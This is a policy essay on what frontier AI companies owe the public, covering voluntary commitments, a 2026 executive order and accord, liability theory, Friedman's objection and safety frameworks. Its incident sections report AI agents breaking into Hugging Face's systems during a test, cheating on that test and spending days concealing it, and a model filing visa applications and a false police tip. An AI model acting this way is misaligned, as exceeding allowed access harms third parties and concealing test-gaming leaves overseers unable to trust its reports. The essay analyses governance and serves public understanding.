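# What AI companies owe the public: responsibility, self-regulation and legal liability for AI risk

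## What governments have asked of AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and, when someone sets them up as agents, carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. These abilities can also cause harm. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws will help defenders repair them, but it will also help intruders exploit them, and an intrusion may harm people who never used the model or agreed to anything.

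Since 2023, governments have repeatedly told these companies that they have a responsibility to protect the public from such risks. The European Union and some American states have made part of that responsibility legally binding. The federal government of the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, has mostly made requests instead. These appear in commitments, an executive order and a one-page accord signed by the president, and they often use legal language.

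### Responsibility, expectation, duty and liability

An AI company's responsibility to the public is a moral duty to reduce the risks that its work imposes on people outside the company, whether or not any law enforces it. Similarly, a man who lives beside a public park with a large, strong dog ought to keep the dog from biting strangers, even if his country has no law about dogs.

A government expectation is conduct that a government asks for without a legal penalty for refusing. Suppose a town council writes to every owner of a large dog, asking them to use a muzzle in the park. An owner who ignores the letter may damage his reputation, and the council may lose patience and pass a by-law next year, but nobody can punish him for ignoring the letter. If the council does pass the by-law, he has a legal duty to use the muzzle. Legal liability means the legal consequences he may then face, such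 as a fine for breaking the by-law or a court order to pay the hospital bill of someone his dog has bitten.

A dog owner may do everything the council's letter asks and still have a dog that knocks a child over. He may have to pay the hospital bill even if the town has no by-law, since courts in many countries make careless people pay for the harm they cause without needing a specific rule. So when an official tells an AI company that it has a "duty" or an "obligation", we learn very little from the word alone. It is more useful to ask what happens to a company that refuses.

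### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 order

In July 2023, several leading developers agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. In the preamble to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House wrote that companies have "a profound obligation to behave responsibly" and "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them to the public.

The companies' actual commitments were more modest. They agreed to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests would look in particular at biological, chemical and radiological risks, at hacking, and at whether a model can copy itself. The companies would work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with each other. They would guard the weights of unreleased models (the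 trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance by offering bounties. They would also develop ways to mark AI-made images and sound, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The last two commitments concerned research on harms such as discrimination, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all others released by then.

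The preamble asserts a moral responsibility to achieve a result, a safe product, but the eight commitments the companies agreed to are mostly to activities such as testing, reporting, guarding and researching. A company could run the tests, find something alarming, publish it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the eight. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that managing the risk would take new laws and enforcement. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

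The next two texts came from international summits. The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration. They agreed that developers of the most powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems. This wording leaves room for others, such as businesses that use the models, to bear some responsibility too. No company signed the declaration, so it is best read as a claim about companies' moral responsibility, without specific commitments yet.

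The companies' signatures followed at Seoul in May 2024. There, as Longterm Wiki's *16 companies committed to publish frontier AI safety protocols* summarises it, 16 developers committed to publish protocols for identifying and managing catastrophic risks, with red-teaming, evaluations and risk thresholds. A threshold here is a level of danger that the company fixes in advance. These protocols are now usually called safety frameworks: a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Seoul text went some way to close the gap in the 2023 list, because the signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, and no government took on the job of checking. (Whether the companies then did as they had promised is a separate matter,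 and a mixed one.)

Similar pledges have continued to come from Britain. The latest is a set of ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, as LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles, so they are not strictly a government request.

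The promised regulation did not arrive in Washington, where President Trump's administration took a different view. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening section credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But the order also contains a new request. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would engage with the government before releasing a frontier model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). An administration official has since said that the framework is final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes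 AI framework, official says* (2026).

The main request is that developers give the government early access to their models, though accounts differ slightly on the timing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes up to 30 days for the government to assess a model before release. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR reads the order as giving the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners", who also receive it early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. If BGR is right, ordinary customers wait longer than Cameron's summary suggests, because a second stage of limited access follows the 30 days. The 30-day limit was a compromise between the up to 90 days allowed in a May draft and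 the 14 that some in the industry had pushed for.

The order was a drastic shift, as Cameron's title has it, in one respect, because an administration hostile to regulation had asked to see the most powerful models before other people did. The lawyers at Alston & Bird saw continuity, and they are right about what happens to a company that refuses. Their *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. An agency could spend 30 days with a model, dislike what it found, and have no power under the order to stop the release. The order was firmer about crime. Latham & Watkins note that it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Events the following month raised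 the question of what to do when no person had set out to break into anything.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers to download. The best public figures come from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills, and that about 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. He also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to conceal it, and that the break-in was an offshoot of this larger effort.

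OpenAI has acknowledged that the breach was serious but rejected a lawsuit over it as "completely without merit". A *New York Times* report in September that executives had disregarded internal security warnings months earlier did not help the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, both describe the report.

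Governments' requests so far had treated release as the danger and testing as the precaution, but in this incident the test caused the harm. The duty in the 2023 preamble applies to a company about to put a product before the public, and the preview in the June order also comes before a release. A developer could have fully met the 2023 duty by putting nothing unsafe on the market, and this would not have prevented the harm to Hugging Face.

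Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also warned that policymakers do not know how many such incidents occur, because many may never become public. Neither he nor anyone else outside the companies could give a figure.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day before that hearing, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies met at the White House and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the second title does not mean that the accord covers only future systems.

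Six companies signed. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the people who did so on their behalf: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is chiefly a maker of the chips on which the others train their models. They declared that the safe development of a technology is the responsibility of the company that makes it, and that the company should work so as to earn the confidence of its customers and of people at large. Each company then agreed to take four steps:

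1. Run internal controls, during training as well as deployment, that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend). The controls should address cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes whatever problems arise.
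3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The first step is clearly a response to the events of the summer. It mentions hacking by the models themselves, and it covers training, which a rule about releases does not. The other three steps are about who checks whom, and they improve on the 2023 commitments, which offered little on that subject beyond outside red-teamers. But the third step has a weakness. An auditor who asks whether controls are operating as intended is checking them against the company's own intentions, so controls that were meant to do too little can still pass.

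Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump at the announcement, told reporters that the commitments are voluntary and that the statement "sets forth expectations". Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes both men and reports Trump saying that the companies would police each other because, if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake".

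Though "morally binding" is an odd phrase, it does mean something. A company should keep its agents out of other people's computers whether or not it signs anything, so signing adds a promise to a responsibility the company already has. The promise is specific enough for a journalist or an investor to check, for example by finding out whether the company has a board committee. But calling the promise morally binding doesn't create a consequence for breaking it. Trump did say that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch those who put AI to bad use. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses for deceiving the public.

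Trump also justified leaving the policing to the companies by saying that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He is partly right, since the developers do have most of the expertise. But his argument fits badly with the accord, whose third step depends on outsiders doing roughly what he says is very hard.

The signatories disagreed, at least in tone, about whether anything should follow the accord. The text refers vaguely, according to Basu, to future "laws or regulations", and leaves open whether the steps could one day become law. Amodei, who had been urging the industry to slow down, called the accord "a start", as did Zuckerberg. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as closer to complete and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The prospects for a statute that week supported Sacks's view, since Trump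 still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

### The October demand for disclosure

In the second week of October, Anthropic told the government about several incidents it had discovered in late September. During testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that the model had not hacked its systems. Separately, the police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the government's reply on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

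The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body whose co-chairs include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then act to remedy any harm. They told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public, and to offer help to anyone it had harmed. They wrote that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and called it a critical national security obligation. The demand covers all AI companies, not only the six that had signed in September.

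Unlike the earlier requests, the October statement calls for companies to report trouble outside the company immediately, rather than to a committee of their own board, as under the accord. This would address at least part of Senator Kim's worry about incidents that nobody hears of. Anthropic told the government that at least a week had passed between its discovery and its report.

Officials described the change as a mandate, and Curi and colleagues treat it as the end of an approach that had been "voluntary at least in name", but that may be premature. The full statement cites no statute. It bases its authority on the president's creation of the Force, a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers and the government's general responsibility to protect Americans. It says delay "will not be tolerated", but it alternates between "must" and "expect", and Curi and colleagues note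 that it did not make clear what penalty a company would face for staying silent. The government has used much harsher language but has still not issued a binding rule. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with Washington may well obey anyway, and whether officials may lawfully apply this kind of pressure is a separate question.

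## Why developers are said to owe the public protection

The officials who wrote these texts mostly asserted that AI companies have a responsibility to the public, and gave few reasons for it. The reasons are older than AI. They come largely from economists who wrote about smoke and straying cattle and from lawyers who wrote about accidents. Applied to frontier developers, they make an argument like this:

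1. Frontier developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to bear them.
2. They know more about these risks than anyone else does.
3. They can often reduce the risks more cheaply than anyone else can.
4. They profit from the work that creates the risks.
5. So they owe the public reasonable protection from the risks, and a government may ask for that protection on the public's behalf.

The conclusion also depends on a moral principle, which is roughly that someone who exposes strangers to a serious danger should take the precautions whose benefits outweigh their burdens, counting the strangers' losses as well as their own. Almost everyone would accept this for the man with the large dog. People dispute whether the four factual claims are true of AI companies, and whether a company's managers can owe strangers what a dog owner owes them.

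### Risks that fall on strangers

OpenAI's customers pay for models that the company has tested. One of those tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. The economist Pigou described this kind of harm in *The Economics of Welfare*. One person, while providing a paid service to another, incidentally does a "disservice" to other people, who cannot make him compensate them. Economists now call such a cost an externality. Pigou distinguished an investment's private net product, which is what the investor gains, from its social net product, which also counts gains and losses to everyone else. Because businesses look to the private product, they tend to invest too much in activities that harm outsiders and too little in precautions that protect them. Pigou thought that "certain specific acts of interference" could then leave the country better off.

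Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $500 million and works for one year. It cuts the chance that the developer's models will cause a public loss of $1 trillion that year from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected loss is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss to the public | $2 billion | $1 billion |
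| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $500 million |
| Total expected cost to everyone | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost to a company that pays for none of the loss | $0 | $500 million |

The safeguard costs $500 million and reduces the expected harm to the public by $1 billion. But a company that would not have to pay for any of that harm loses $500 million by buying the safeguard.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to a tenth of a per cent. A real company would also be less indifferent to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build human-level AI, drops the usual assumption that all the harm falls on outsiders, because a bad enough outcome would hit the developers too. If the disaster would also destroy $100 billion of the company's own value, the safeguard would be worth $100 million to the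 company's owners, a fifth of its price. They would need to have $500 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

Customers also want safe models and will pay something for them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The model provider, however, could invest too little, because it did not capture the full value of its safety work. If a developer can underinvest in safety that its own trading partners want, it has even less reason to pay for safety that benefits strangers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and assumes that developers ignore the costs of catastrophic risk when making decisions about release and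 scaling. This is slightly overstated, because a catastrophe would also harm the developers, but they do give those costs too little weight.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that restraining someone who does harm also harms him, and that economists who followed Pigou overlooked this when they asked only how to restrain him, which was the wrong question. In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy an extra $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give the steer up, so he will still keep it only if it is worth more than that to him. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the herd is the same size either way, and the law affects only who pays whom.

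By the same reasoning, the public could buy the safeguard. It would cost each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States about $1.50 and save each of them about $3 in expected losses, if all the losses fell there. But nobody is going to arrange this, because someone would have to find the people at risk, negotiate with the company, check that it had installed the safeguard, and deal with everyone who would rather let the neighbours pay. Coase was aware of these difficulties, and thought regulation was particularly likely to help where a harm, such as smoke, affects many people. He also warned that regulations are written by fallible officials under political pressure, and that doing nothing is sometimes the best option. So Coase gives some support to a government that acts for the public, but not to everything it might ask for.

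Externalities are everywhere, though, and most of them wrong nobody. The legal scholar Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposed a way to pick out the risks that do give people a claim. Two motorists endanger each other to about the same degree, so each has to put up with the ordinary risks of driving. A pilot endangers the people under the flight path, who do nothing comparable to the pilot. Fletcher called the pilot's risk nonreciprocal, and argued that anyone it injures has a right to compensation. (It may still be unfair to make the pilot pay if he has an excuse, for example that he could not have known of the danger.)

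A frontier developer looks more like the pilot than the motorist. A retired teacher in Leeds may be at some risk from a model being tested in San Francisco, but she poses no risk to the people testing it. This could change as AI becomes common. Fletcher discusses an English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring coal mine. The mine's owner won, but Fletcher thought he would have lost in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and neighbours exposed each other to the same danger. People who send AI agents across the internet likewise impose risks on each other, but they do so as users. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the rest of the population doesn't expose those companies to a comparable risk.

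Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle, using a series of cases to argue that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. If Slavny is right, the argument about AI companies has to rely less on who imposes the risk on whom. It still holds up well enough, because it already includes the claims that developers can reduce the risk cheaply and that they profit from it.

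Fletcher contrasted his principle with a more familiar test of whether a risk does society more good than harm. A developer would fare better under that test, because it could argue that new medicines or cheaper software made the risk worth running. Those benefits could justify building the model, but not leaving out the safeguard, because that would expose the public to $1 billion of extra expected loss to save $500 million.

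### Who knows about the risk and who can reduce it

A developer has access to a model before the public does. It can test the model, read the records of what its agents did, and compare it with earlier versions. Outsiders see much less. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the practices of frontier companies as often highly opaque, with little to show how they test their models or manage the risks. The companies therefore know more than outsiders partly because they disclose so little, and they have little reason to object when a government asks for more information.

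Still, developers know their models better than they know the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, points out that developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats, which matters when a foreign state may be trying to steal a model. A developer may also know very little about the hospital or power station that uses its model. And some dangers are new to everyone. Fletcher's excuse for people who could not have known of a risk would cover a few of these, but not those that an ordinary test would have revealed.

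The claim about cheapness comes from Guido Calabresi, who wanted accident law to keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that if nobody is certain whether an activity is worth what it costs society, the law should put the cost on the party best placed to find out. For accidents and pollution, this suggests the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, which lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi meant this idea to replace the usual inquiry into who was at fault.

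The developer is clearly that party for many precautions. It chooses what goes into the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful examples from that data can be ten times as effective as later defences against people who retrain a model for harmful purposes. Doing so may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also fix a flaw for all users at once. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including informing the public about a model's evaluations and risks.

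Others are better placed than developers to take some precautions. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which helps no matter which AI model the customer consulted. A hospital can keep its own software up to date. Some risks come from interactions among many systems and institutions that no developer controls. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are a special case. A developer can choose not to publish one, but cannot recall it afterwards or make people install a repair, so it can prevent harm most easily before release.

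When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily pay that party to act. This again tends to point to the developers, since a handful of AI companies could pay DNA makers to screen their orders far more easily than several hundred million citizens could. Calabresi and Melamed were writing about where the law should place costs, however, and they did not think efficiency was the only test. A society may also care how its rules distribute wealth. Concern about distribution is unlikely to favour leaving the losses with the public, since most of the people at risk are much poorer than the companies.

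Many experts would accept this division of labour. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. In each of three anonymous rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study defined responsibility in terms of who can address a risk, who should, and whose inaction would let the harm happen. The responsibility ratings therefore partly reflect the experts' moral judgements, which a survey cannot show to be correct.

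The same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody took new precautions. These numbers are averages of the experts' beliefs. They also cover AI worldwide, so they can't be used to judge whether 0.2% a year is a sensible figure for one company.

### Who profits

Developers' profits matter little to the argument. A charity that trained an equally dangerous model and gave it away would owe the public the same care, and so would a company that had never made a profit.

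Profit does help answer a complaint about who should pay. Keating argues in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* that fairness favours spreading the costs of accidents among the people who benefit from the risk. If a developer buys the safeguard, its customers and owners, who both gain from the model, will share the $500 million. If it does not, the larger cost falls on whoever happens to be harmed.

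Developers might answer that the public benefits too. Pigou's account covers services as well as disservices, and a model that speeds up medical research will help patients who never pay the company. Perhaps the public owes developers something for this, and a government could pay for such research. But a new drug that helps one person does not compensate another who loses his savings in a cyberattack.

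### The state's duty and the company's responsibility

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, distinguish what governments owe the public from what companies, including AI developers, owe it. States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses by others, including businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, meaning they should avoid infringing them and address any harm they are involved in. The state's duty is part of international law, while the company's responsibility is "a global standard of expected conduct", separate from legal liability. The Principles create no new obligations in international law.

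This responsibility goes beyond compliance with national law and applies whether or not the state meets its own duties, so a developer still has it even if Congress has passed no law. Good works do not make up for a failure to meet it. The 2023 commitments included work on cancer and climate change, which is welcome, but under the Principles that work would not offset the harm from a careless test.

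"Respect" is also narrower than "protect". Under the Principles, a developer should stop or prevent harms caused by its own work. If a harm is linked to the developer only through a customer, the developer should use whatever influence it has over the customer and, if it has too little, consider ending the relationship. The developer does not have to defend the public against earthquakes or a rival's model. Reasonable protection, in the argument's conclusion, is best understood in this limited sense.

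Under the Principles, states should say clearly that they expect companies to respect human rights. A government may therefore, in principle, ask companies for something it has not made compulsory, but asking does not fulfil the state's own duty. States should also enforce their laws, look for gaps in them, and consider a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. A state is not automatically responsible for what a company does, but it may be at fault if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate and punish abuses.

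Companies should practise due diligence by finding out how their work affects people, acting on the findings, checking whether the action helped, and reporting on it. They may fold this into their ordinary risk management only if it covers risks to other people as well as to the business. Covering both would be a change of habit. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures about AI, reproduces a technology company's annual filing from February 2025, in which the company mentions "reputational harm and increased liability exposure" and concedes, without detail, that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society". Companies write such filings for investors, who mainly want to know what could happen to their money, and the people who bear the other risks have no equivalent document.

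UN bodies have applied the Principles to AI. One such project, described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, concluded that due diligence by the developers of advanced models would give businesses that build on those models an important basis for managing their own risks. Governments' duties have had less attention. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the UN human rights office addressed them in a June 2026 report that again recommends a mix of regulation and incentives to hold companies accountable. The Principles fit AI risk imperfectly, because a list of human rights covers a death or a loss of privacy better than a trillion dollars of economic damage.

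### Friedman's objection

These arguments assume that a company's managers can owe the public more than obedience to the law. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that for the most part they cannot, because executives are employees of the company's owners. In his view, their job is to do what the owners want, which is usually to make as much money as possible within the rules of society.

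An executive who buys the $500 million safeguard when no law requires it is spending shareholders' money, unless the money comes from customers through higher prices or from staff through lower wages. Any of these people could have spent their own money on safety. If she spends it in a way they would not have chosen, she is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Societies control taxation through elections, separate branches of government and courts, all of which the unelected executive bypasses.

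Friedman was aware of externalities, since one of his examples is an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires. His objection is, if anything, stronger for AI than for pollution. The whole country should decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster medical research, yet under the Seoul commitments each company decides this alone when it sets its own threshold. A very cautious executive imposes her values on everyone else just as a reckless one does. Friedman also criticized businessmen who called for wage and price guidelines, and he might have objected to the 2026 accord on similar grounds, because a president asked six companies to spend their shareholders' money on a public purpose without a vote in Congress.

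He also had practical doubts. An executive knows how to run her company but has no special knowledge of how to stop inflation, or of how much her shareholders should sacrifice to stop it. If she tries anyway, the shareholders may dismiss her, or customers may leave for a less scrupulous competitor.

The point about expertise is the weakest part of the case for AI. An executive fighting inflation is working outside her field, but a developer that tests its own model knows more about it than almost anyone in government. The developer is therefore a good judge of how to reduce the model's risks, though it may misjudge how much risk is acceptable.

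The comparison with taxation has a deeper problem, because Friedman treats reducing pollution like holding down prices or hiring the long-term unemployed. A company that holds down its prices helps with a problem that it did not create, or did not create alone, whereas a company that buys the safeguard reduces a loss that it would otherwise impose on other people. If it saves the money, the public bears an extra $1 billion of expected harm, which nobody voted for either. Friedman's own ideal is a market in which no one coerces anyone and all parties to a deal benefit "or they need not participate", but people who live with the risks of a frontier model cannot decline to participate. He accepted that some matters like this need a political decision, and his remedy would be a law.

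Stakeholder theory, the usual rival to Friedman's view, holds that employees, customers, suppliers, neighbours and other people whom the company affects have claims on it, as its owners do. On this view, considering the safeguard is part of the executive's job. But the theory gives her no clear rule for cases where these claims conflict, so she could justify almost any decision by appealing to some group's claim. Profit, as Friedman says, is at least a straightforward measure.

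The argument about AI companies needs only one part of the theory, the claim that owners cannot authorise a manager to do to strangers what they could not decently do themselves. If the man with the large dog hires someone to walk it, he can choose the park and the length of the walk, but he cannot release the walker from the responsibility to hold on to the lead.

### Where the law is missing

Boise State University's *Who is Milton Friedman*, a textbook chapter, suggests that the differences between Friedman and stakeholder theory may be smaller than they look. Friedman's own text supports this, since it requires executives to follow "ethical custom" as well as law, and to avoid deception and fraud. If decent people do not expose strangers to grave danger to save a little money, an executive may have to take some precautions even when no statute requires them. But custom is a vague guide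 to a technology this new. It rules out running no tests at all, but it is very little help in deciding whether a particular $500 million safeguard is worth buying.

Friedman anticipated the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and now want to get their way undemocratically. That is a good answer if the legislature has heard the evidence and rejected the proposal, but a poor one if legislators do not know about the problem. Senator Kim complained that incidents inside AI companies may never become public. A developer that keeps alarming test results to itself, and then points out that voters have not demanded a safeguard, is relying on ignorance it helped to create. Even someone who agrees with Friedman about spending has a reason to want such a company to disclose what it knows.

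Lobbying raises a similar difficulty. Suppose Congress is considering a bill to require the safeguard, and $50 million of lobbying would defeat it, leaving the company $450 million ahead. Friedman's rule does not clearly forbid this if the company tells no lies. But Friedman confined executives to profit because he expected elected bodies to look after social goals, and this executive has spent her shareholders' money to stop them from doing so. She cannot then treat the absence of a law as the public's considered decision. Under the stricter United Nations principles, companies should keep their lobbying consistent with their responsibility to respect human rights, and should not undermine states' ability to meet their own obligations.

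Some lobbying is still legitimate, because companies know things that legislators need to hear and some bills are bad. If a bill would force developers to spend $5 billion for the same $1 billion of public benefit, a developer has good reason to oppose it, and can do so while still buying the $500 million safeguard.

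## What companies have promised and how far they kept it

Where no law requires a safeguard, the public depends mainly on self-regulation, in which companies write their own safety rules, apply them, and check their own compliance. Some of these rules are promises to governments, such as the eight commitments of 2023. The more detailed rules are in the safety frameworks that developers promised at Seoul to publish.

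### How a safety framework works

A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might become able to do. The company tests its models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the framework requires certain safeguards, and someone at the company must decide whether they are good enough to justify training the model further, using it or releasing it.

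Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. For example, if tests showed that a new model could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon, the policy might have required filters to block such help and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the filters were ready but the protection was not, Anthropic had promised to stop and wait.

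The current policy is looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, relies heavily on a roadmap of safety work and on regular risk reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are. It still has thresholds, including one for the speed of AI research. If AI does much of the work of building the next AI, people have less time to understand each model before a stronger one arrives. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold under the July revision if it finds that its models' abilities are improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automation of the research must also plausibly be the cause.

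No single test can measure that. Anthropic has to compare rates of progress, using an internal index of its models' abilities among other evidence, and judge how much of any speed-up comes from AI rather than from other causes, such as buying more chips. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers safeguards that include monitoring the models its own staff use, confining models to closed environments during training and tests, and protecting the weights. A new model is also reviewed before it goes into use inside the company, which matters because a model can do harm long before any customer sees it.

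The people who make these decisions mostly work for Anthropic. The original policy committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and under the 2024 and 2025 versions this officer and the chief executive decided together whether the safeguards were good enough. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. Outsiders did review parts of that report in the autumn.

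### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how far 16 companies had kept the eight commitments of 2023. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models or offers bounties to people who report flaws. A company earned a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

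OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, while Apple came last with 13%.

| When the companies signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |

(The individual scores printed in the paper give the September group an average of 42.9%, probably because one of them is a misprint. The gap is large either way.)

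The gap does not show that the early signatories were more sincere. Six of the seven were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all large companies and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, no better than the weakest of the September group. Some of the later signatories train few models of their own, and Wang and colleagues accept that some commitments did not suit these companies. Lack of time does not explain the gap well, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

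The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which cannot be right. It would take 11 points in total, and the five companies that scored had at most two each.) This weakness is serious because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the developer keeps on its own servers. Eight companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information about risks with the government. Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for marking AI-made images and sound was 92%, but half the companies make no models that produce either, so many of them passed without doing anything.

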